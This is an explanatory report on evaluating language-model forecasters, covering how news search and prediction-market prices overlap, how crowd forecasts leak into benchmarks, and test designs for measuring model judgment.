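The superforecasters probably improved on the crowd forecast they were shown. On the 57 market questions that have now resolved, they scored 0.083 and the due-date crowd forecast scored 0.100. The first results showed almost no difference, with 0.074 for the superforecasters and 0.073 for the crowd, but they again favoured the crowd by scoring unresolved questions against its own later forecasts. Karger and colleagues did not ask a second group to forecast without seeing the crowd forecast, so ForecastBench cannot show how accurate either the superforecasters or Cassi's current system would be on market questions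 without it.

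## How news search and market prices overlap

Traders read the news, so a market price already reflects some of what a search would find. If the overlap were complete, a model with the price would gain nothing from searching. In the most direct test, search and the price each still provided most of their benefit when the model already had the other. But that test has only 76 questions, and parts of its design probably make the overlap look smaller than it is.

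### Four versions of one forecaster

Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on the 76 market questions from ForecastBench's first round, with and without agentic search, and with and without the market price in the prompt. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites so the system could not look up prices itself. The table gives Brier scores.

| | No search | Agentic search | Gain from search |
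|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Price in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Gain from the price | 0.013 | 0.010 | |

The price itself, submitted unchanged, scored 0.096.

Search added 0.028 when the model had the market price, which is 90% of the 0.031 it added without the price. Alur and colleagues conclude that having the price greatly reduces the effect of search. They point out that adding the price closes about 42% of the gap between the versions without and with search (0.013 of 0.031). That percentage compares the sizes of the two gains but doesn't show that they come from the same information. If the price had supplied 42% of what search provides, search would have added only about 0.018 once the model had the price.

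Together, news search and the market price improved the score by 0.041. One way to divide this improvement between them is to add them in both possible orders and average the results. Search improves the score by 0.031 when added first and 0.028 when added second, for an average of 0.0295, or 72% of the total. The price improves it by 0.013 when added first and 0.010 when added second, for an average of 0.0115, or 28%.

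These shares would differ for other models. In the paired ForecastBench runs, adding the market price improved models without news by 0.133, ten times as much as here. Without the price, those models did little better than guessing, whereas o3 without search was already fairly close to the price's accuracy on these 76 questions.

### Why the real overlap is probably larger

The price looks less valuable here partly because o3 used it badly. Without search, o3's forecasts scored 0.007 worse than the price in its prompt. If o3 had copied the price, the price would have improved its score by 0.020, and adding search would have improved it by only 0.021, from 0.096 to 0.075. Search would then help a third less when the price is available, and the average contributions would be 0.026 for search and 0.015 for the price.

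Search may also have covered news from after the price was recorded. The freeze value in the prompt was probably about ten days old, while the search ran up to the due date of 21 July 2024. A current price would have reflected the news from those ten days.

Leaked outcomes would also make the overlap look smaller. Traders in July 2024 could not know how the questions would turn out, so a leak gives the model information that the market price doesn't contain. Under the strictest check in the audit described earlier, the effect of leaks on these questions would be at most about 0.005, which is still larger than the measured overlap of 0.003.

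### What 76 questions can show

Alur and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the four scores. On the same questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.022 better than the market price. That difference was about twice as large as the gains from adding the price, yet it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

The overlap is even harder to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain gains. Given the rounding in the published scores alone, the overlap could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.005. Once sampling error is included, it could easily be zero. It could also be 0.013, in which case the market price would add nothing after a news search.

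The four versions may also differ in more than their inputs. Alur and colleagues say they switched off the supervisor and the recalibration for their search tests, but the version with both inputs has the same score as the full system, and they describe the two versions with search as their best-performing configuration. If only those two versions used the extra steps, some of the apparent gain from search came from those steps. On all 498 ForecastBench forecasts, the supervisor and recalibration improved the score by 0.0064. Subtracting that from both gains leaves search improving the score by about 0.025 without the price and 0.022 with it, so the overlap stays the same.

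The result would change if only the version with both inputs used the extra steps. Search would then improve the score by about 0.022 with the price and 0.031 without it, and the price would improve it by only about 0.004 after a search. This case is less likely, because Alur and colleagues present the 0.085 and 0.075 scores as results from the same configuration without and with the price.

### The comparison with superforecasters

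On these 76 questions, the AIA Forecaster's headline score was 0.0753, which matches the score of the version given the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.0740. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, 0.011 worse than the superforecasters. The superforecasters also saw a crowd forecast, so the headline comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the system could match them using news alone.

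The claim that the system matched superforecasters on the whole benchmark depends much less on the market price. Only 76 of the 498 forecasts are on market questions, so a score 0.010 worse on those would raise the overall score by about 0.0015, from 0.1076 to 0.1091, which is still below the superforecasters' 0.1110.

### Mixing a forecast with the price

Another way to look for overlap is to average the model's forecast with the price and check whether the mixture is more accurate than either. Let M be the price's Brier score, F the model's, and D the mean squared distance between the two forecasts. If the mixture gives the model a weight of w, its score is

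(1 − w)M + wF − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the separate scores. The last term is the improvement from combining forecasts that disagree. If a model finds only what traders already know and interprets it as they do, its forecasts will be close to the price, D will be small, and combining them will barely help.

In the live test from August 2025, searching the news brought the system's forecasts closer to market prices it could not see, which is direct evidence of some overlap. The remaining gap between forecasts and prices, typically about 23 percentage points, could reflect errors by the model, the traders or both.

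Alur and colleagues tested mixtures of the system's forecast and the market price on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. They forecast each market at five dates. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106. Applied to these scores, the formula gives a typical gap of about 21 percentage points between the system and the price. The gap in the live test was similar, so the system probably didn't have the price here either.

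If so, its research added information the price lacked, but only enough to improve the price's score by 0.005. Leaks could explain part of this gain. The interval may also be too narrow, because the five forecasts for each market share an outcome.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best mixture gave the system 87% of the weight. When Alur and colleagues tested mixtures on questions not used to set the weights, the score was 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075. They concluded that the price added no information. But the system's score matches that of the version that already had the price, so the test probably shows only that counting the price twice helps little.

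### FABENCH's comparison with Polymarket

FABENCH shows more clearly that search can make up for a missing price. Wang and colleagues withheld Polymarket prices from the models. On the 54 questions linked to that market, every model trailed it without search, but six of the eight came within three index points of it with search. The market prices were from less than a minute before the forecast date, so traders and models had access to the same public news.

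Wang and colleagues suggest that search lets a model gather the same public information that traders use. That is plausible, but two forecasters can be equally accurate without knowing the same things. If a model and the market have equal Brier scores, averaging their forecasts improves the score by a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. With a typical gap of 20 percentage points, the improvement would be 0.01. If the model had nearly reconstructed the market price, averaging would gain almost nothing. The FABENCH results include neither the gap nor the score of the averaged forecast, so we can't tell from them whether the model reconstructed the price or was equally accurate using different information.

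The Polymarket price is also a fairly weak benchmark on these questions. Many of the markets had little trading, and 21 of the questions came from other sources and the researchers matched them to Polymarket contracts later. For 19 of those 21, the contract used a different source to settle the outcome or a different rule for postponements, so traders were pricing a slightly different question.

Differences of two or three points could also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues give no intervals for the comparison with the market. Their intervals for comparing two search methods were several points wide on 233 questions, and those for similar comparisons on 54 questions would be about twice as wide.

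### Systems that have both and still trail the price

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that takes up to ten steps, such as searching or reading a page. At each step, it updates its probability estimate and a short summary of the evidence for and against the event. A setting controls whether the prompt includes the crowd forecast. Murphy reports that including the crowd forecast substantially improves accuracy on market questions and calls it the most powerful single input for those questions.

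This seems to conflict with the AIA result, in which search contributed more than the price. But the crowd forecast was much more accurate on Murphy's 200 market questions, from two ForecastBench rounds in late 2025, than on the 76 questions in the AIA test. Submitted unchanged, it had a Brier score of about 0.034 on Murphy's questions (81.5 on the Brier Index), compared with 0.096 on the AIA questions.

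Murphy also tested three models with and without the running summary. All of them had both search and the crowd forecast. The table gives their Brier Index on market questions.

| Model | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

Without the summary, all three models scored below the crowd forecast in their prompts, even though they could also search the news. So accuracy depends on how a model combines the two inputs as well as on having them. With the summary, both Gemini models scored above the crowd forecast, but GPT-5.4 did not improve, and Murphy does not know exactly why.

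The main version of the system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the summary and a different method of combining its runs, scored 83.8. That is 2.3 points better than the crowd forecast, but the difference is not statistically significant. The system scored 0.1 points below the crowd forecast in the first round and 5.1 points above it in the second.

A model can make its forecast worse by counting the same news twice. Suppose a market price implies a 60% chance of an event, and the model finds an article that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Bayes' rule doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, which raises the forecast to 75%. But if traders have already read the article, the price already reflects it, and the forecast should stay at 60%.

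Murphy tried this kind of calculation on 80 questions, starting from the market price where there was one and from 50% otherwise. A language model estimated how strongly each set of search results supported the event, and the formula reduced the weight of that evidence to avoid counting the same information more than once. The most accurate version gave the evidence 35% of its full weight, which would raise the forecast in the example to 66% instead of 75%. Other versions were most accurate with a weight of 5% or zero.

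The best version scored 65.7 on the index, compared with 63.1 for the starting probabilities and 70.4 for the ordinary agent. The low weights may mean that much of the news was already in the price, but they could also result from repetitive search results or poor estimates by the language model. Murphy chose the weights using the same questions used for scoring, so these scores may be slightly too high.

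The market price may also partly replace recalibration. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, a standard recalibration improved the index by 1.5 points without the crowd forecast and by 0.7 with it. However, giving the agent up to 60 days of past prices on Polymarket and Manifold questions did not seem to improve on web search alone.

### Early and late in a market's life

News search may add less to the market price as a market gets older. Soon after a market opens, few people have traded, and a model that reads the news may find facts that the price doesn't yet reflect. By the end, traders have had much longer to find the same facts and act on them.

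In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested this with ten models and 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Each model forecast each market at five time points before it resolved, with and without web search. Relative to the market, the models did best early on and when the outcome was very uncertain, and much worse near resolution and when traders strongly agreed. Search improved every model's accuracy overall but reduced it in 12% of the combinations of model and time point. Averaging two models' forecasts reduced the error but did not beat the market overall.

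The models probably didn't become less accurate as the events approached. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a separate test without market prices, three models with search answered about 62–65% of questions correctly in the first third of the forecasting period and 77–80% one day before the outcome. If models improved similarly on Kalshi, they fell behind because the market improved faster.

Part of the market's late advantage may come from its more extreme forecasts rather than from better information. Prices often approach 0 or 100% near the end, so a model that avoids extreme forecasts would trail the market even if it had found all the same news.

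Timing may also have put the AIA Forecaster at a disadvantage on the 322 markets, because one of the five forecasts for each market came from the day before it closed. The best mixture gave the price two thirds of the weight at every date. If Lee and colleagues' pattern also holds for these markets, a better mixture would give the model more weight when a market opens and the price more weight as the market nears closing.

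## Test designs that keep the crowd's forecast away from the model

A language-model forecaster is more useful on questions that have no prediction-market price, since anyone can look up a price that exists. Alur and colleagues warn that results from models with access to prices may not carry over to questions without them. Leaving the price out of the prompt is not enough to test a model without a crowd forecast, because a model that searches the web can find the price there. None of the main designs blocks every way of finding the crowd's forecast while still letting the model research freely.

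### How a crowd forecast reaches the model

A model can get the crowd's forecast most directly from the market's own page. Good Judgment suspects that entrants on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard look up live prices just before they submit, but offers no evidence.

Different prediction markets and bookmakers often give nearly the same probability for an event. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket's price for a Trump win in the 2024 American presidential election averaged 59.5%. That was 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's price and one to two points above the Betfair exchange and the bookmakers. A model that could not open Polymarket would have lost very little accuracy by reading a bookmaker's odds instead. If Polymarket's price was well calibrated, even a constant gap of 2.4 points would worsen the expected Brier score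 by only 0.0006.

News articles also quote market odds. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 99% of traders on Kalshi predicted no change in interest rates. That figure was probably the market price rather than the share of traders who held that view. Either way, a model that found the article would have had the market's forecast without visiting Kalshi.

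Ordinary financial markets also provide a crowd forecast for interest rates. CME FedWatch, a free online tracker, converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities for each Federal Reserve rate decision. Roughly, if a cut would lower the rate by 0.25 percentage points and futures prices imply an average fall of 0.20 points, the tracker shows an 80% chance of a cut.

Polls of forecasters combine human predictions without any trading. Examples include surveys of economists and the average of analysts' estimates for a company's earnings.

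Published statistical models are different because they can disagree with the market. In the 2024 election, nearly all non-market forecasts gave Trump a lower chance than Polymarket did throughout the period. One of them, Silver Bulletin, moved towards Trump for two weeks after the Democratic convention and then back, because it had adjusted for an expected temporary rise in Kamala Harris's polls that didn't happen. No market price moved with it. A language model that repeated Silver Bulletin's number would have looked independent of the market without doing any forecasting of its own.

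### The Financial Times test of Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the Federal Reserve's rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, the AI system did about as well as the market. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed CME FedWatch and Polymarket as starting points.

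The newspaper controlled for the model's training cutoff, which helps keep outcomes from the model. Such controls don't keep out crowd forecasts, because a FedWatch reading from the week before a meeting is legitimate information that was available before the forecast date.

Matching the market is therefore weak evidence that the system could forecast interest rates by itself, but it doesn't prove that the system copied the market either. Good Judgment reports that before the September 2025 meeting, the market price implied a chance of a cut in the low 90s percent and the AI system's forecast was below 90% for a time, so the system did not simply repeat the price.

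Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who stayed at 100% and were right. But the difference in accuracy was small. When the cut came, a forecast of 100% scored 0, one of 92% scored 0.006 and one of 88% scored 0.014. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test could have covered only about 14 decisions, and the market was probably close to certain about many of them. So few decisions can't show whether the AI system or the superforecasters can improve on the market.

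### No price and no tools

ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard uses the strictest design. The models get the question and a standard prompt, with no crowd forecast on market questions, no search and no extra training. They can't look up the market price, but they may remember a crowd's view from their training data.

This design also withholds recent news from the model. The market price on the due date reflects events since the model's training cutoff, so a model without tools will usually do worse than the market even if it reasons well. Suppose a market stood at 55% at the cutoff and has since risen to 90% on new reports. A forecast of 60% would look poor against the current price, even though it is reasonable compared with the price at the cutoff.

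*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the last price on the forecasting platform Manifold before the model's training cutoff, so that the model and the crowd have roughly the same information. This works only for markets that were already open by then. If nobody had bet before the cutoff, the comparison uses the probability set by the market's creator, which is 50% by default. Beating that number is only weak evidence that a model can match a crowd.

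In the same preprint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools had a Brier score of 0.273 on 208 questions, worse than always answering 50%. But when an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the model had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 68% of the time. Its forecasts therefore contained some information about the outcomes, which the Brier score obscured because the probabilities were badly calibrated.

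ForecastBench also adjusts scores for question difficulty differently on the Baseline leaderboard. It measures difficulty by the market's error on the Tournament leaderboard, but estimates it from the forecasters' own results on the Baseline leaderboard, because the organisers consider the current price an unfair reference for models without tools. Dominus compared the published difficulty estimates for 2,987 market questions over five days in August 2026. All of the Baseline estimates changed and none of the Tournament estimates did, so a model's Baseline score can change even when its forecasts don't.

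Dominus reports that the organisers plan to retire the Baseline leaderboard, though the Forecasting Research Institute did not list this among the planned changes it published in July. Retiring it would end ForecastBench's regular ranking of models that answer market questions without seeing the crowd forecast. The Tournament leaderboard would not replace that ranking, because its entrants may use the market price.

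### Search with market sites blocked

Blocking prediction-market sites lets the model read the news but removes its most direct way to see the market price. Alur and colleagues blocked the sites of the largest prediction markets. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market domains in FABENCH and checked each address before and after any redirect. They also withheld the search engine's summaries, which can show part of a blocked page. A model that tried to open a blocked page got the same error message as for any page that failed to load.

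Neither block keeps out news articles that quote prediction-market odds. The language model that screens FABENCH's web pages removes information from after the forecast date but keeps earlier forecasts, because a person forecasting on that date could have read them. Wang and colleagues instruct the forecasting models not to use prediction-market probabilities. The test therefore depends on the models ignoring any they find, and the paper doesn't report how often they did. The ban also doesn't cover interest-rate trackers or surveys of economists, and about half of FABENCH's questions concern finance or the economy.

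Blocking market sites may remove some useful material, such as traders' comments that link to new evidence, but it leaves most of the news available.

The effect of a few crowd leaks also depends on how far the model's score is from the market's. On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 forecasts of liquid markets, their system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. If one forecast in ten had simply repeated the price, and those questions were typical, the other forecasts would have scored about 0.1275. The leaks would then have improved the overall score by less than 0.002, though the same share of leaks would help a weaker forecaster much more.

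In Alur and colleagues' live test, the system's forecasts typically differed from the hidden market price by about 23 percentage points, so it can't have copied the price on most questions. Wang and colleagues don't report this gap for FABENCH, so readers can't check for copying there in the same way.

### A closed collection of documents

In a closed collection, the model can search only documents that researchers gathered in advance. FABENCH's archive, for example, excludes current market pages and bookmakers' sites, but its news pages can still include odds.

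The main advantage of a fixed collection of documents is that researchers could search all of it for odds, delete those passages and give every model the same cleaned text. They could also run each question with and without the deleted passages to measure directly how much accuracy comes from quoted crowd forecasts. On the live web, they would have to find the odds again each time the search results changed.

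Any rule for deleting forecasts must not depend on the outcome. Wang and colleagues report that the filter in Agentic Time Machine, another backtest, has access to the correct answer and withheld a prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the result. If a filter removes correct predictions more often than wrong ones, the remaining text will mislead the model. Deleting every quoted probability avoids this.

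A closed collection can also lack useful pages, such as those of companies and regulators. Some collections take a lot of planning too. BTF-2 gathers pages for each question while that question is still open, so each new set requires work before the events happen. FABENCH avoids that work by using a news archive that others compile continuously.

### Checking the model's research log

Researchers can also tell the model not to use crowd forecasts and have a second model read its research log. If the log contains a crowd forecast, they discard the answer and run the question again. This could catch odds from any source, including news articles and bookmakers, but nobody appears to have tested it.

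The checker would have to read the search results as well as the final explanation, because a number can influence a model's forecast even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The *Financial Times* system listed its sources, so it would be easy to check.

Rerunning rejected questions doesn't make up for the crowd forecasts a checker misses. Suppose 30 of every 100 runs contain a crowd forecast and the checker catches 24 of them. It accepts the other 76 runs, and six of those (8%) contain a crowd forecast. Rerunning the 24 rejected questions produces the same share among the newly accepted runs, so the overall share stays at about 8%.

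A real checker could do better or worse than that. In the hand-checked sample from Alur and colleagues' audit of outcome leaks, the judge caught 16 of 25 leaks. A phrase such as "72% on Polymarket" is easier to recognise than a subtle hint about a later event, but "investors widely expect a cut" also conveys a crowd forecast, and the researchers would have to decide whether it counts.

A bigger problem is that the runs left after rejecting these will tend to be the ones that searched least. Almost any thorough search on a Federal Reserve decision, for example, will find a rate tracker. The test would therefore understate what the model can do with news. On some questions every run might fail the check, and dropping those questions would remove the events that attract the most public attention.

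Removing the odds before the forecasting model reads the page would avoid these problems. FABENCH already uses a language model to screen every web page for later information, and Wang and colleagues put the cost of that screening at about $1,200 for all their runs. The screening model could also mark quoted probabilities during the same pass, probably at little extra cost.

### Questions without a visible crowd

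Researchers can instead choose questions with no available crowd forecast. Metaculus's bot tournaments have used several versions of this design.

Under the 2024 rules in Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, only bots could enter, and Metaculus hid its crowd forecast, the Community Prediction, on open questions. Five to ten questions opened each day and closed 24 hours later, and only the forecast a bot had in place at closing time counted. Other forecasters therefore had little time to publish a view on the exact question.

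A crowd forecast hidden on one page can still be available elsewhere on the web. Metaculus took some of the 2024 questions from its Quarterly Cup, a tournament for people, so humans were forecasting the same events. A bot could also look for a similar contract on another platform.

For its later comparisons with professional forecasters, Metaculus ran a separate tournament for the professionals on a third of the bots' questions and hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. This design is more expensive than using a market's forecasts, which are available at no extra cost, because the organisers need skilled people to forecast each question.

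More recent tournaments use more questions that the public can forecast. For spring 2026, Metaculus planned to import most of the questions from its regular feed to compare bots with the Community Prediction. For the summer, Metaculus (2026) combined questions from the main site with others written for the tournament. On the imported questions, a bot with web access may be able to find the Community Prediction unless Metaculus hides it until the bots' deadline. The model leaderboard described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* also covers most of the platform's open questions, using one fixed prompt for all models.

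The questions written for the tournament are better protected, because no other page has a forecast for the same wording. Metaculus also says its writers largely avoid the entertainment topics common on prediction markets. But they concentrate on important world events, many of which have their own markets.

Automatic generation can produce questions that have no market price. Metaculus' MiniBench creates about 60 questions every two weeks from public data such as economic statistics and share prices. FABENCH's 254 generated questions mostly had no equivalent on Polymarket, where 249 keyword searches found matching contracts for only 21 of them.

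A question without a market can still have a crowd forecast. FABENCH asks whether a company's earnings will beat a threshold based on its own guidance or its previous year's result. If analysts expect earnings well above that threshold, a model can largely answer the question by reading their average estimate. Researchers would need to check for analysts' estimates and surveys as well as markets.

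Questions for which no crowd forecast exists may also be unusual in other ways. They may concern obscure events with little news coverage, or data series where extrapolation helps more than judgment about people. A low score could mean that the model depends on crowd forecasts, or that the questions are hard to research.

### Subtracting the crowd instead of hiding it

Researchers can also use questions that have a crowd forecast and measure what the model adds to it. They need a market price from the same moment as the model's forecast, so that any advantage from later news isn't counted as part of what the model adds.

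*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a live test that scores each forecast against the market price at the deadline for committing it, with no trading by the models. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, and the size of their accounts measures their success. A model gains little in either test by repeating the market price.

Trading profit is harder to interpret than an accuracy score. *Prediction Arena* treats a winning purchase at 20 cents as evidence of an advantage, but if the market is well calibrated, one in five such purchases would win by luck. Profit also depends on how much the model stakes on each bet. Before an event resolves, the test values open bets at the current market price, so a model can gain when traders change their minds, even if the new price is less accurate.

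A score relative to the market also depends on the mix of questions. Dominus found that when the market's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error was larger. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes this problem.

A copied market price and an equally accurate independent forecast both score zero against the market, so researchers can also test whether blending the model's forecast with the price improves on the price alone. In liquid markets, Alur and colleagues' blend scored 0.106, better than either the price or their system alone.

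### Why a worse forecast can still help

Adding a less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one when the two draw on different information. In an invented example, 400 bills come before a parliament. Traders know whether the government supports each bill but have overlooked a committee's vote. A model knows how the committee voted but not whether the government supports the bill.

| Government | Committee | Bills | Bills that pass | Market price | Model's forecast |
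|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Approved | 100 | 90 | 80% | 60% |
| Supports | Rejected | 100 | 70 | 80% | 40% |
| Opposes | Approved | 100 | 30 | 20% | 60% |
| Opposes | Rejected | 100 | 10 | 20% | 40% |

The market scores 0.16 and the model scores 0.24, which is much worse. Both are well calibrated. For example, 60% of the bills to which the model gives a 60% chance pass. But the committee's vote still matters after accounting for the government's position. If a forecaster starts with the market price, adds ten percentage points when the model's forecast is 60% and subtracts ten when it is 40%, the score improves to 0.15.

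A weighted average captures only part of this benefit. The best one gives the model 10% of the weight and scores 0.159. This average uses the committee's vote but also pulls every forecast towards 50%. A blend like Alur and colleagues' can therefore understate how much information a model adds.

The earlier formula for the score of a blend also gives the best weight for the model. With M and F for the market's and the model's Brier scores and D for the mean squared distance between their forecasts, it is

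w = (D − (F − M)) / 2D,

or zero if this is negative. The model gets some weight whenever its score is worse than the market's by less than D. For the bills, F − M is 0.08 and D is 0.10, which gives a weight of 10%.

The condition also identifies a model that only adds noise to the price. As shown earlier, uninformed adjustments to a well-calibrated price worsen the expected score by their mean squared size, so F − M equals D and the model's weight is zero.

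Blending a model's forecast with a market price can improve a badly calibrated price without adding any information about events. For example, if prices are too extreme, averaging them with any cautious forecast will help. Researchers should therefore first recalibrate the price using other questions, then check whether the model still improves it. They should also fit the blending weights on some markets and test them on others, because several forecasts on the same market share one outcome.

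### A test with forecasts before and after the price

The two approaches can be combined. Researchers would choose questions with active markets and let the model research each one with market sites blocked and quoted odds removed. After the model gave a first forecast, they would record the current market price, show it to the model and ask for a second forecast without further searching.

A separate copy of the model should also reconsider its first forecast without seeing the price. Otherwise, an improvement that came from reconsidering could be mistaken for an effect of seeing the price. Averaging several runs of each version would reduce random variation.

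Each comparison then answers a different question.

| Comparison | What a better score for the first item means |
|---|---|
| First forecast and a constant 50% | The model can forecast these events without the crowd |
| First forecast and the price | The model could replace the market on these questions |
| Blend of first forecast and price, and the recalibrated price alone | The model has information or judgment that the price lacks |
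| Second forecast and the copy that reconsidered without the price | Seeing the price helps the model |
| Second forecast and the price | The model improves on the price when it has it |
| Second forecast and the blend | The model combines the two better than a fixed formula does |

A model's first forecast could be less accurate than the market price and still improve a blend of the two, as happened with Alur and colleagues' system. The first forecast could also contain useful information that the model then loses by moving too close to the price in its second. If only the second forecast is accurate, the test shows that the model can use a crowd forecast but not that it can forecast accurately without one.

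Existing tests cover parts of this design. Schoenegger and colleagues had models forecast before and after seeing the human median, but on only 31 questions. Alur and colleagues reported scores on 76 ForecastBench questions for the market price alone, their system with the price, and their system without it. But the system's forecasts with and without the price came from separate runs, and the price was probably older than some of the news.

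A rough calculation suggests that a full test would need about 700 separate markets, compared with Alur and colleagues' 322, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.005 over the market price. This assumes differences as large as those on their liquid markets.

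## What remains for reasoning about people and institutions

Language models that read the same evidence don't forecast equally well, so some of their accuracy comes from judgment. But nobody appears to have measured how much of that judgment concerns people and institutions, such as whether a president will keep a promise or how a court will rule. The differences between models could come from more general skills, such as reading a question's rules closely or avoiding overconfidence.

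### The argument that forecasting is mostly lookup

Without search or a crowd forecast, the models on FABENCH and ForecastBench did little better than a constant 50% forecast. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the average forecast of 15 models did worse than a constant 50% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.313 on 94 questions that resolved after all their training cutoffs. When one event happened and another didn't, the average forecast had given the first a higher probability only half the time.

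More capable models had little advantage on these questions. The average of five small models had 36% more error than the average of ten commercial ones on the study's original 208 questions, but only 9% more on the 94 later questions. Many of the original questions had resolved before the newer models' cutoffs, so much of the commercial models' lead on them probably came from remembering outcomes.

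Models regain accuracy when they can look things up. On FABENCH, the models that opened more pages tended to gain more from search, and on ForecastBench, including the market price in the prompt brought models most of the way to the market's accuracy. One interpretation is that a model forecasts well when someone has already published the answer or something close to it.

### Why needing information doesn't rule out reasoning

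A skilled human without access to the news would also forecast badly. An economist who had missed the Bank of Korea's last meeting would probably have expected another hold, as the models did. Once she read about the split vote and the governor's guidance, her expertise would let her judge how much they mattered.

Removing search can hurt a good forecaster more than a poor one. Suppose two forecasters both score 0.24 without news, where lower is better. With the same articles, the better judge scores 0.12 and the other scores 0.20 (these figures are invented). Taking the articles away worsens the better judge's score by 0.12 and the other's by only 0.04. A large loss of accuracy therefore can't show that a forecaster lacks judgment, since its size depends partly on how well the forecaster used the articles.

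Choosing what to look for also takes judgment. A model is more likely to find a committee's voting record if it identifies past votes as relevant. The link between pages opened and accuracy gained could partly reflect better choices about what to read.

This reply shows only that a model could have been reasoning, since it could have gained just as much accuracy by copying an economist's prediction from the same pages.

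### Comparing models with the market at their training cutoff

The no-news test is fairer when the crowd has no later news either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* makes this comparison by setting each model's forecasts against Manifold prices at that model's training cutoff. The table gives Brier scores for five of the 15 models on the original 208 questions.

| Model | Training cutoff | Questions already resolved by then | Model | Price at cutoff |
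|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | March 2023 | 0 | 0.413 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 27 | 0.347 | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 27 | 0.328 | 0.204 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 92 | 0.286 | 0.142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 156 | 0.273 | 0.132 |

All 15 models had 1.6 to 2.6 times the error of the matching market price. The preprint attributes the gap to traders' ability to combine what many people know, rather than to newer information.

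That conclusion is doubtful for the models with late cutoffs. If a question resolved before a model's cutoff, the "price at cutoff" is the market's final price, and the outcome could have been in the model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the 156 resolved questions but only 44% of the 52 still open. Its score therefore depends heavily on recall of news from its training data.

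GPT-5.4 provides a fairer test, because 181 of the questions were still open at its cutoff. The price beat it by 0.143. Answering 50% every time would have beaten it by 0.097, closing about two thirds of that gap. Besides being overconfident, the model was on the right side of 50% for only 52.5% of the open questions.

The test also left little room for reasoning. The prompt told the models to think briefly, and they had to answer within 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

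The models' forecasts contained a little information. A statistical combination of all 15, with weights fitted on earlier questions, ranked an event that happened above one that didn't about 63% of the time on the 94 later questions. Its Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

### Giving every model the same evidence

A better test of judgment gives every model the same text and no search tool. Any difference in accuracy then comes from how each model uses the text or from what it learned in training. Giving models the same collection of documents to search isn't enough. In *FutureSim* (2026), all the agents search the same 7.4 million news articles, but each writes its own queries, so they retrieve different articles.

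*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without letting them do their own research. It used BTF-2, a set of 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events between October and December 2025, with about 10,100 stored web pages per question. The questions come from an earlier project at the same company, FutureSearch, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). That project used web-research agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later.

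In one run, each model searched the stored pages, typically making 10 to 20 tool calls and reading 5 to 20 pages in full. In the other, the models could not search and all read the same research summaries, which Bosse and colleagues had gathered from the live web. All four models had training cutoffs before October 2025. Forecasts by Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge.

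Liptay and colleagues also split each Brier score into parts:

Brier score = U + calibration error − refinement.

Here U is the score for always forecasting the overall share of events that happened. The reported figures imply that U is about 0.199. Calibration error is high when, for example, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Refinement is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

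| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same summaries | Refinement, own research | Refinement, same summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.073 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

Opus was the most accurate when the models did their own research, and Gemini was the most accurate when they all read the same summaries. The range in refinement shrank from 0.034 to 0.013, so much of the difference in how well these models separated likely from unlikely events came from what they had found. Grok's refinement rose by almost half when it read other people's research. (Its own-research score covers only 1,300 questions, because of technical failures.)

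The models still differ somewhat in judgment. Grok scored 0.022 worse than Gemini on the same summaries, more than chance would explain. GPT-5.4 scored 0.015 worse than Gemini, but its refinement was almost the same, and the gap came from less well calibrated probabilities. Recalibration could close that gap without improving the model's understanding of the people involved.

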